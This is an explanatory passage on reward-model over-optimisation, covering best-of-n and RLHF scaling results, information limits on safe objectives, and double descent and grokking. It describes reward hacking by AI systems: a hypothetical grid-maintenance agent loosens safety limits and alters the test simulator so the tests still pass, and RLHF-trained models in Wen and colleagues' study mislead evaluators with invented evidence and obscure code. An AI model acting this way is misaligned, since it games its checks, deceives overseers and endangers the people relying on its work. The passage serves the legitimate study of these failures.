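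In the model, more optimisation pressure need not lower the true reward. If a developer scores each response by its expected reward given the comparisons, the average true reward of the chosen responses equals their average score, which more pressure can't lower. The declines that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured must have come from another fault, such as a reward model that overrates unfamiliar responses.

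### How well does the formula fit?

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues took a reward model with 70 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used this model to compare the responses in 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They used each smaller model to run best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true reward reached at any n.

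The peak grew very slowly with the amount of data, M. For the smallest reward model, a curve of the form a√(log M) + b explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57%. Across all three sizes, the √(log M) curve explained 97% to 99% when the judge's preferences had no noise. This fell to about 95% or 96% when the researchers added random errors that flipped about a third of the labels.

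The evidence is strong for slow growth but weaker for this exact curve. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost as well without noise (99.0%) and marginally better with noise. The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range, and each fit had only ten points and two adjustable constants. Because those constants were fitted to the data, the experiment tested the shape of the growth but not the predicted size of the gains.

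The result may not carry over to human preferences, because the judge was a model, or to training, because the experiment only selected among finished responses. The judge's scores also weren't quite normally distributed, with a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts that the researchers examined. The assumption that rewards are independent is a more serious idealisation. The judge had compared none of the responses to the 128 test prompts, so if their rewards had been independent of those of the compared responses, the reward models could have gained nothing. They did gain, because responses share features. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for this kind of generalisation, which doesn't explain why the formula fits so well.

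A system can also exceed the ceiling when responses share features. Suppose the judge always prefers the response that gives the correct number of days between two dates. A system that learns this rule from a few hundred comparisons can rank millions of responses that nobody has compared. The data limit then no longer applies, but the divergence limit still holds because its proof doesn't require different responses to have independent rewards.

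### When the information is about noise

The square root comes from older work in statistics. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, asked how much analysts overstate a result when they look at the data before deciding what to report. In their example, Alice has data on 2,000 genes and weight change for 1,000 people. She reports the gene that correlates best with weight change, so the optimizer's curse applies to the correlation she reports.

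Russo and Zou proved that the average overstatement is at most σ√(2I), where σ is the size of the noise in each estimate and I is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, which measures how strongly the choice depends on the noise in this data set. If no gene matters and the errors are independent, picking the highest of 2,000 estimates gives I = log 2,000, and the bound is about 3.9σ. That matches the ceiling for 1,000 comparisons, because both are calculated for the best of about 2,000 normal draws. The gain is real in the preference model, where the draws are true rewards, but Alice's draws are noise, so her gain disappears when someone collects new data.

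The overstatement shrinks when there is a real effect to find. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 estimates, only one of which had a true effect. As that effect grew from one to four times the noise, selection picked the right estimate more reliably and the bias fell. Picking at random from the top 1% also limits the overstatement to at most about 3σ, however many estimates there are. Choosing on one set of data and measuring on another eliminates selection bias, but this protection weakens when developers repeatedly consult the same test set.

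When a system sorts items into two classes and only the labels are noisy, the gap between its true error rate and its error rate on the training labels has an upper bound. This bound depends on the number of labels and on the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a class of rules can fit. With a VC dimension of 100, the average gap is at most about 17 percentage points for 10,000 labels and 2.3 points for a million, however long training goes on. So optimisation pressure alone can't make sampling error arbitrarily large when the system's flexibility is limited.

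### How many bits does a safe objective need?

In both of these results, a useless signal can at worst waste effort. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied a setting where such a signal can do great harm. They asked how many bits of information about a designer's wishes an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. If a proxy contains a million bits of information about the true objective, the designer must have supplied at least a million bits in some form, such as code, ratings or written principles.

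Marklund and colleagues compared the agent with two baselines. The first is an *uninformed policy*, which is behaviour chosen without knowledge of the world or the objective. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, will probably just fall over, which is useless but mostly harmless. The second is an *uninformed objective*, an arbitrary reward given to an agent that knows the world thoroughly. That agent would rearrange the world to suit a reward unrelated to what people want. They call an agent's performance catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold between these baselines.

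In one example, a utility company has a coding agent maintain an energy grid's software and rewards it for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a change accepted. A very capable one might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. It could loosen the limits to reduce outages and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company would be worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

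A simplified case shows why a safe objective can require so many bits. Suppose 1% of all outcomes are safe, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, but the agent finds out and brings about the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest. We can picture the outcomes as divided into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The proxy therefore needs to rank a safe outcome first in many groups, and information about one group doesn't help with another.

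For the agent to end up safe half the time, it takes at least 2.3 bits per group. (This is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads half the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time.) The total is at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. The general theorem has the same form: the bits needed per group divided by the attainability.

A few hundred kilobytes is far less than Marklund and colleagues had in mind, which was perhaps terabytes to specify one outcome in full, times millions or billions of outcomes. For the theorem to yield a terabyte per group, fewer than one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion could be safe. Safe outcomes could conceivably be that rare if every possible sequence of log files counts as an outcome, but then a designer could rule out most of the bad ones with a single general instruction, such as to leave the safety limits alone.

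The theorem excludes such instructions by assuming that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Marklund and colleagues partly relaxed this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, so learning about one teaches the agent about the rest, but different cells remain independent. They argued that this needn't reduce the number of bits, because outcomes in the same cell may all be attainable or unattainable together. But if the agent can nearly always reach some cell, such as "the grid runs as it did last year", 1/attainability is close to one and the bound is weak. The bound for a real system therefore depends on how broad the cells are and how easily an agent can reach them, and nobody has measured either.

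The theorem also assumes that what the designer values is independent of what is attainable. But people's wishes depend on what is attainable, since they form in a world where many acceptable outcomes are within reach. The gap between the two baselines is also an assumption about the world and doesn't follow from counting bits. In the preference model, an agent with a useless proxy earns μ, the same as an agent that does nothing. In the setting of Marklund and colleagues, it does worse than an agent that does nothing, because they assume that competent but misdirected effort typically leads to an outcome much worse than the present.

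If that premise holds, a moderately capable agent can do better than both extremes. Marklund and colleagues considered an agent that starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, with a KL penalty for moving away from it. They proved that with any nonzero number of bits of information about the objective, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure beats the uninformed policy, as long as the policies the agent starts from sometimes differ in value. Under light pressure, the agent only changes the odds among behaviours that are about as harmless as doing nothing, and a little information about the objective is enough to favour the better ones. The result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, doesn't provide a method for finding a suitable proxy or level of pressure.

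All these results are about an objective that the designer specifies once, before the agent learns about the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered letting the designer keep revising the objective instead. Marklund and colleagues suggested this too, along with letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The designer would then only have to supply information about outcomes that come up.

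### What can computation add?

AlphaZero is an obvious objection to any argument that a small signal can teach only a little. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet the program learned to play better than any human from those rules and its own games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games for training. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, a champion program at the Japanese game of shogi, in under two. After full training, it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. During training, it rediscovered the twelve most popular human chess openings.

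People can reuse some of what AlphaZero found. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in its chess games that were absent from human games, extracted new concepts from the network, and checked that another AI system could learn them. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied examples of these concepts, and all four did better afterwards. Four players are a small sample, but this is the most demanding of the three tests of insight, and AlphaZero had learned everything from a fixed signal. The knowledge is still specific to its game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

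This success seems to conflict with information theory. According to the data processing inequality, if we compute Y from X, Y can't contain more information about a third variable than X does. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Since a short program can run the whole of AlphaZero's training, the trained network would contain hardly more information than the rules by this measure. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) traced the conflict to an assumption behind both arguments, that whoever receives the information has unlimited computing power. For such a receiver, a strong Go network would add nothing to the rules.

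Epiplexity is a proposed measure of how much structure someone with limited computing time can find in data. Of all the programs that can predict the data within a fixed computing time, it uses the one that minimises the sum of the program's length and the average length of the data after the program has compressed them. The program's length is the epiplexity, and the length of the compressed data measures what still looks random.

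Finzi and colleagues illustrated this with rows of 64 cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to random starting rows and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models learned rule 15 almost at once, since it produces simple repeating patterns. They made no progress on rule 30, whose results they could not distinguish from random. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly as they found more structure. Three equally short rules thus gave the models very different amounts to learn.

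The order of the data also affects how much a model learns. When Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, putting the final position before the moves made the records harder to predict, but the models learned more structure from them. They say such reordering can also improve performance on different tasks, even though the training score gets worse. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed, but they caution that this structure may be irrelevant to any particular task.

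### Consequences of rules and information about goals

In Go, winning is both the training signal and the true objective, so Go isn't a counterexample to the limits on preference data. Self-play works out what that objective implies in positions that are new to the program, but adds no information about the objective itself. The theorem about catastrophic objectives doesn't apply to Go either, because one short rule fixes the value of every outcome and the rewards for different outcomes are far from independent.

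Preference comparisons are usually a mix. Some contain enough information to identify a rule, and a system can then compute what that rule implies in any number of new cases. Others record a taste or priority that no known rule implies. One way to tell which kind of gap remains is to ask what someone could work out with the signal, general knowledge and unlimited computing power, but no way of contacting the designer. That person could find the best move in any Go position. They could also use the company's twenty tests and their knowledge of the calendar to fix the date program for any two modern dates.

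But Britain used the Julian calendar until 1752 and dropped eleven days when it changed over. If all twenty tests use later dates, no amount of computing will show whether the company wants those eleven days counted, but a single extra test would.

More computation can even make an incomplete objective more dangerous, because the agent learns more about what it can do without learning more about what the designer wants. A grid agent that practises for a million hours in an accurate simulator will learn how far it can loosen the safety limits before anyone notices.

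## What happens when a language model is trained against a learned reward?

Developers of chat models routinely optimise against incomplete objectives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, because people are too slow and expensive to rate every answer during training. The reward model's scores are a proxy for human judgements, which are a proxy for what the developer wants.

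### A large model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would be expensive, because they would have to rate new answers at every level of optimisation pressure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true objective. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n in some runs and reinforcement learning in others, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

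On average, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Scores on single questions were much noisier. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy with 10 draws picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws it picked a remark about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000 draws it picked a description of a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. The gold model was only a stand-in for people, and here it rated a wrong answer above the right one.

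### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Set the starting model's average gold score to zero, and measure gold scores in standard deviations. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α describes the early gains, and β describes how much further optimisation reduces them.

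The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). It returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. If α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, the gold score peaks at 0.6 when d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 draws. At 60,000 draws, roughly 400 times as many, the gold score has dropped to about 0.4.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is α − β log d − β. This is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, with a score of 0.90. The exponential makes the peak very sensitive to β. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.15, the peak moves to about 106 nats and the score rises to 1.55.

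The best-of-n curve has stronger support than the reinforcement learning curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula from data up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They picked the reinforcement learning formula after trying several alternatives, and it can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Both formulas also imply that the gold score eventually falls without limit, which no finite experiment can confirm.

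Gold scores peaked and declined at a much larger KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. The two methods looked much more alike when gold scores were plotted against proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing runs of one method, but ten nats of KL divergence from reinforcement learning don't represent the same optimisation pressure as ten nats from best-of-n.

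### What moved the peak?

With larger proxy reward models, optimisation could continue for longer before the gold score declined, and the gold score rose higher. In the reinforcement learning runs, α barely depended on the proxy's size, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attributed the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. They took the smaller β as a sign that larger reward models are more reliable on unfamiliar answers.

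More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. The researchers also tested whether repeated training on the same comparisons could replace new ones. Random guessing gives a prediction loss of 0.693 (lower is better). One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The new data also substantially improved the gold score after optimisation, while the repeated passes didn't improve it.

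A larger language model overfitted to the proxy about as much as a smaller one, although a more capable model might be expected to find the proxy's errors faster. The model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards.

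Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tried the standard precaution, a penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score. Its only benefit was that training converged at a smaller divergence, so it worked like early stopping. They cautioned that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Training without a separate reward model

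Some newer methods skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses each human comparison to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the starting model's probabilities as the baseline. This leaves no separate score to exploit, so one might hope that over-optimisation would disappear.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, with seven settings for how far a model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the data set. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. The curve from the earlier reinforcement learning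 experiments fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d (the square root of the KL divergence), the shape of the best-of-n curve, so these data don't settle the exact form.

When the limits on movement were loose, models did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. They hadn't yet trained on most of the comparisons, so repetition can't explain the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor a model's accuracy in ranking preferred answers above rejected ones during training was clearly related to the quality of its summaries. This supports the fourth premise of the argument from a fixed signal, that nothing in the signal reveals the change.

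Rafailov and colleagues traced the problem to comparisons that leave most of the model's behaviour undetermined. Suppose one judge prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and the starting model gives the two equal probability. Any model that keeps them equal then minimises DPO's loss. It could give each 50%, or give each 1% and leave 98% for answer C, which nobody has rated. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data. This is sampling error, since comparisons that included C would constrain its probability.

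The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, and the largest was much less prone to it. In these methods the language model is also its own reward model, so making it larger improves the proxy too, which also helped in the earlier experiments. The result therefore need not contradict the finding that the language model's size hardly matters.

### When the judges are people

Because the gold model supplied both the training labels and the final scores, Gao, Schulman and Hilton couldn't detect errors in human judgement. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied tasks where they could check people's judgements against known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code for problems that had an average of 34 tests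 each.

Researchers trained one reading model on general preferences from a public chatbot site and another on human ratings of arguments about reading passages. A pilot study had found that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the programming model was rewarded when its code passed the two easiest tests. Evaluators, 35 for reading and 10 for programming, then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

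| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, it improved, and those models misled people far less often. That control makes it unlikely that the tasks were too hard for the models to learn.

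The trained reading models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators thought of, although the model had never seen those tests. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the first test. So what the model had learned about how people check code carried over to new cases. In one example, the trained model's program looked better to the evaluator than the original model's, although it passed 26.8% of the full tests and the original's passed 58.3%.

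Evaluators were likely to make mistakes because they had only three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words) and ten minutes for each program. More time might have narrowed the gap. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the true objective stalled rather than declining, so the results don't strictly show over-optimisation. But the evaluators did become less accurate, which harms anyone who has to decide whether to rely on an answer.

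This is specification error. Hiring a thousand more people to make the same hurried checks would give a more precise estimate of what hurried people approve of, but the model would still learn to satisfy them.

### Selecting answers at the time of use

A company can also over-optimise without training anything, by using best-of-n on each user's request. According to Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, true quality can keep improving, keep getting worse, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve as selection gets stricter. A proxy can have errors without causing a decline. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount, which still ranks every answer correctly.

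The best-of-n curve can change direction more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it can't, whatever the true reward. Their conclusion does hold if quality changes direction at most once as one moves up the proxy's ranking. But suppose answers are good if the proxy ranks them between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The chance of selecting a good answer is about 61% with 3 draws, 5% with 45, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000. A developer who stopped at the first decline would do about as well as one who drew 1,000 answers, but much worse than one who drew 5,000.

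Rewriting a model's standing instructions is another way to apply optimisation pressure without training. Wahi reports that changing a production system's instructions raised an automated judge's acceptance rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at identifying defects did not change.

### Stopping early and staying close

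If the curve has a single peak, one remedy is to stop there. Khalaf and colleagues proposed HedgeTune, which estimates the peak from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It can choose the number of draws for best-of-n, or tune a softer selection rule that usually picks high-scoring answers but sometimes picks others. In an artificial test where the proxy was misleading only for the top 5% of answers, the tuned soft rule gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 draws onwards. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was not to select.

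Another approach is to penalise large departures from the starting system more heavily. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) recommended replacing KL divergence with chi-squared (χ²) divergence. Both measures use the ratio of an output's probability under the optimised system to its original probability. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the optimised system's outputs, while χ² divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where the KL divergence was only 0.02 nats, the χ² divergence would be about a million.

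Laidlaw and colleagues proved a guarantee for a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is r under the starting system's behaviour. With both gains measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

This follows from writing the proxy as r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Moving to the optimised system can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) of the proxy's gain, and the true reward must account for the rest. If r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. At χ² = 4, the lower bound is negative, so the same proxy gain does not guarantee any true gain.

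Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in four simulations and in RLHF with a large reward model as the true objective. In RLHF, the starting model scored 16.37. Training lowered this to 9.16 without a penalty, but raised it to 16.81 with the best KL penalty and to 16.94 with the best χ² penalty. The choice of penalty mattered much less than having one, and the 0.13 difference between the two was smaller than the variation between runs under the KL penalty. The gain from the KL penalty is consistent with the earlier finding that it works like early stopping, because the comparison was with training that continued well past the peak. Stopping at the right time might have helped just as much.

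The distinction mattered more for systems that act over many steps. In one simulation, a policy controlled insulin for patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The policy could stay close to the starting policy at every step, giving only slightly less insulin each time, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Training with penalties on individual actions produced no improvement over the starting policy. Training with a χ² penalty on how often the system reached each combination of situation and action closed most of the gap between the starting policy and one trained on the true reward.

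These methods limit the damage from both sampling and specification error because they work the same way whatever the reason the proxy is wrong. They don't correct the proxy, though, and they still rely on some knowledge of the true objective. HedgeTune needs true scores for its sample, and Laidlaw and colleagues reported results for the penalty strengths that performed best under the true reward. A developer who can't measure the true objective would have to guess how strong to make the penalty.

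### Doubting the score

Another group of remedies is meant to detect when the reward model is unreliable. A developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use either their average score or the lowest score, which requires an answer to score well with every model. An ensemble cancels errors that differ between the models but leaves the ones they share.

The formula for normal errors shows how much averaging reward models could help. Suppose true value and error both have variance 1, and half of the error variance is common to all the models. With one model, an answer's expected value is 0.5 times its score. Averaging five models raises that multiplier to 0.625, and adding more can't raise it above 0.667. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from experiments in 2023, writing in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward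 hacking".

Pessimistic scoring lowers an answer's score when there is little evidence to support it. It can also reject unusual answers that really are better. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, to test a version designed to avoid this. As the number of draws increased, accuracy rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-n, but kept improving with the pessimistic version. This result is encouraging, though it comes from one kind of task, in which every answer is either right or wrong.

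Ensembles and pessimism mainly reduce the harm from sampling error. They work best on answers unlike anything in the training data, where reward models should disagree or be uncertain. If human judges consistently prefer confident, well-organised mistakes, every reward model will learn that preference from plenty of examples, so there will be no uncertainty for these methods to detect.

### Collecting new judgements

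The remedy that adds information is to pause training, collect human judgements of the model's current answers, and train a new reward model on them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated the benefit of repeating this by assuming that each round follows the same curve and that the rounds' distances add up. Under these assumptions, dividing a total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k. In the example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, covering the distance of 4.48 in four rounds instead of one would raise the score from 0.90 to about 2.14.

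They calculated this but didn't test it, and they expected it to stop holding once the rounds became too short. The calculation also concerns labels for the model's current answers, which are more useful than extra labels for its old ones. Aouad and colleagues found that the returns from simply enlarging the original set diminish quickly.

New labels reduce sampling error, and they can also correct specification error if the judges notice it. A judge who sees that a model's answers have become padded, for example, can start marking padding down. But in Wen and colleagues' experiments, the programming evaluators were wrong 31% of the time before the model was trained and 46% afterwards, so a second round of labels from the same people would have been less accurate than the first. Giving them more time or better tools might have helped. The only remedy that Wen and colleagues showed to raise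 correctness was replacing the approval signal with the answer key, which existed because other people had already worked out the answers and written the tests.

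## Why do larger models and longer training often generalise better?

In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, larger reward models postponed over-optimisation, while the size of the language model trained against them hardly mattered. A reader of statistics textbooks would have expected larger reward models to overfit more. In the traditional account, a model with few adjustable parameters is too rigid to capture the pattern in its data. Adding parameters reduces its error on new cases at first, but eventually the model starts fitting noise in the sample and the error rises again, so a graph of error against model size is U-shaped. The usual argument for early stopping applies the same reasoning to training time.

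Engineers routinely train large neural networks until they fit their data almost perfectly, and these networks often predict new cases accurately, even when many of the training labels are wrong. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a textbook's contrary warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

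### Ten points and three models

Sohl-Dickstein's curve-fitting example shows how this can happen. He fitted three models to the same ten points. Each model was a weighted sum of fixed, randomly chosen curves, and training adjusted only the weights. The model with 4 weights couldn't pass through all the points, but it followed their trend smoothly. The model with 10 weights passed through every point but swung wildly between them. The model with 10,000 weights also passed through every point, and it joined them smoothly.

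Each point gives one equation that the weights have to satisfy. Four weights can't usually satisfy ten equations, so training finds an approximate fit. Ten weights can satisfy them in exactly one way, which typically takes large positive and negative weights that cancel at the ten points but not between them. With 10,000 weights there are infinitely many exact solutions. Some of these also swing widely between the points, so how well the model generalises depends on which solution training finds.

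Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For models of this kind, if the weights start at zero, it ends at the exact solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) takes this standard result as its starting point. The result holds because every adjustment is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights never acquire a component that does not affect the training predictions. Such a component could only increase the norm.

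A model with more weights can fit the same data with a smaller weight norm. Suppose the model has to output 2 at a point where every curve has height 1. A single curve needs a weight of 2, but four curves need weights of only 0.5 each, for a norm of 1. Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with 40 weights and then with 4,000. The norm fell from about 695 to 159, and the fitted line became smoother. They described choosing the smoothest exact fit as a form of Occam's razor, but this choice helps only if the true function is smooth.

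### Error that falls, rises and falls again

Belkin and colleagues also fitted models of this type to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. As they added weights, the error on new images followed the textbook U and peaked when there were as many weights as images, where the model could not classify new digits at all. Beyond the peak the error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U. They called this pattern double descent and also found it in small neural networks and in averages of decision trees. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the pattern back a further three decades.

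*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the peak mostly to noise and recommends linear regression as one of the cleanest solvable examples. In one such regression, there are 100 data points whose labels contain noise with variance 1, and p independent, normally distributed features with equal variance. For the smallest-norm fit, noise adds p/(99 − p) to the average squared error on new cases when p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) when p is above 101.

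| Weights (p) | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

With 10,000 weights the model fits all the noise in its training data and is barely affected by it on new cases. (The table leaves out errors from missing the true pattern, which can be large.)

*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same pattern in modern image classifiers and translation models. It proposed that the peak depends on the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Extra capacity may do harm when that number is close to the size of the training set, but helps when the number is much smaller or much larger.

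Training for longer also lets a model fit more examples, so the same pattern should appear over time. In a test with 20% of the labels randomised, a large model's error on new images fell, rose and then fell again within a single run. A medium-sized model could only just fit its data by the end. Its error fell and then rose, so stopping early would have given a better result. The smallest models kept improving. Extra data can even hurt, by moving a model to the point where it can only just fit its training set. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 sentence pairs than with 4,000.

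The peak was most pronounced when labels were noisy, and without noise it was sometimes only a plateau. Nakkiran and colleagues also couldn't quantify "much larger". *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally doesn't appear when developers measure how language models improve with size, perhaps because ordinary precautions such as early stopping remove it. A language model trained on each text about once is also unlikely to fit its training data exactly. Its gains from size probably belong to the first descent, which is consistent with the textbook account.

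### Where does the noise go?

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which an exact fit to noisy labels does almost no harm. To illustrate these conditions, suppose there are 100 training cases, each with one useful feature with variance 1 and 10,000 irrelevant features with variance 0.0001 each.

Every training case has its own random pattern of irrelevant features, so the model can store the noise in that case's label in weights that match the pattern. A new case has a different pattern, which hardly overlaps with the stored ones, so little of the noise comes back out. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, up to constant factors, the extra error is the variance of the noise multiplied by

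k/n + n/R

Here n is the number of training cases, k the number of important directions in the data and R the effective number of unimportant ones. In the example this is 1/100 + 100/10,000, or 2%. The first term is the usual error from estimating the useful feature from noisy data, and the second is the error from storing the noise.

The total variance of the irrelevant features also has to be small compared with the number of cases. Here it is 1, with 100 cases, and the model recovers about 99% of the useful feature's true effect. If each irrelevant feature had variance 1, the total would be 10,000. The model would then use these features to fit the signal as well as the noise, and would recover only about 1% of the true effect.

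So a model can overfit completely with almost no harm to its performance on new cases. Its training score is perfect, and the last improvements in that score came entirely from fitting noise, as the third premise of the argument from a fixed signal predicts. Bartlett and colleagues cautioned that their theorem doesn't apply directly to deep networks. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* finds that even in linear regression, harmless overfitting can depend on the exact distribution of the data and on how one measures the size of the weights.

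### From stored answers to a rule

In double descent, a model does well on new data despite having memorised its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported a more surprising result in *Grokking*, where a network memorised its training data and then learned the rule behind it after far more training on the same data.

Their best-known task was division modulo 97, which is clock arithmetic with 97 hours. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The researchers trained a small network on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

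The network answered nearly all the training problems correctly in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-back half stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after nearly a million. Validation loss, a finer measure of error on the held-back problems, rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, so early stopping would have ended training long before the network learned the rule.

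Models took longer to generalise when they had less data. On a related task, when the training set contained 25–30% of all problems, removing another 1% increased the typical time to generalise by 40–50%. Within limits, then, more computation could make up for less data, but even a small loss of data required much more computation.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A rule that generates thousands of answers can use smaller weights overall than are needed to store each answer separately, so weight decay favours the rule once both fit the data. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the amount of data needed to generalise compared with most other measures they tried. The million-step run generalised without it, however, so it isn't necessary.

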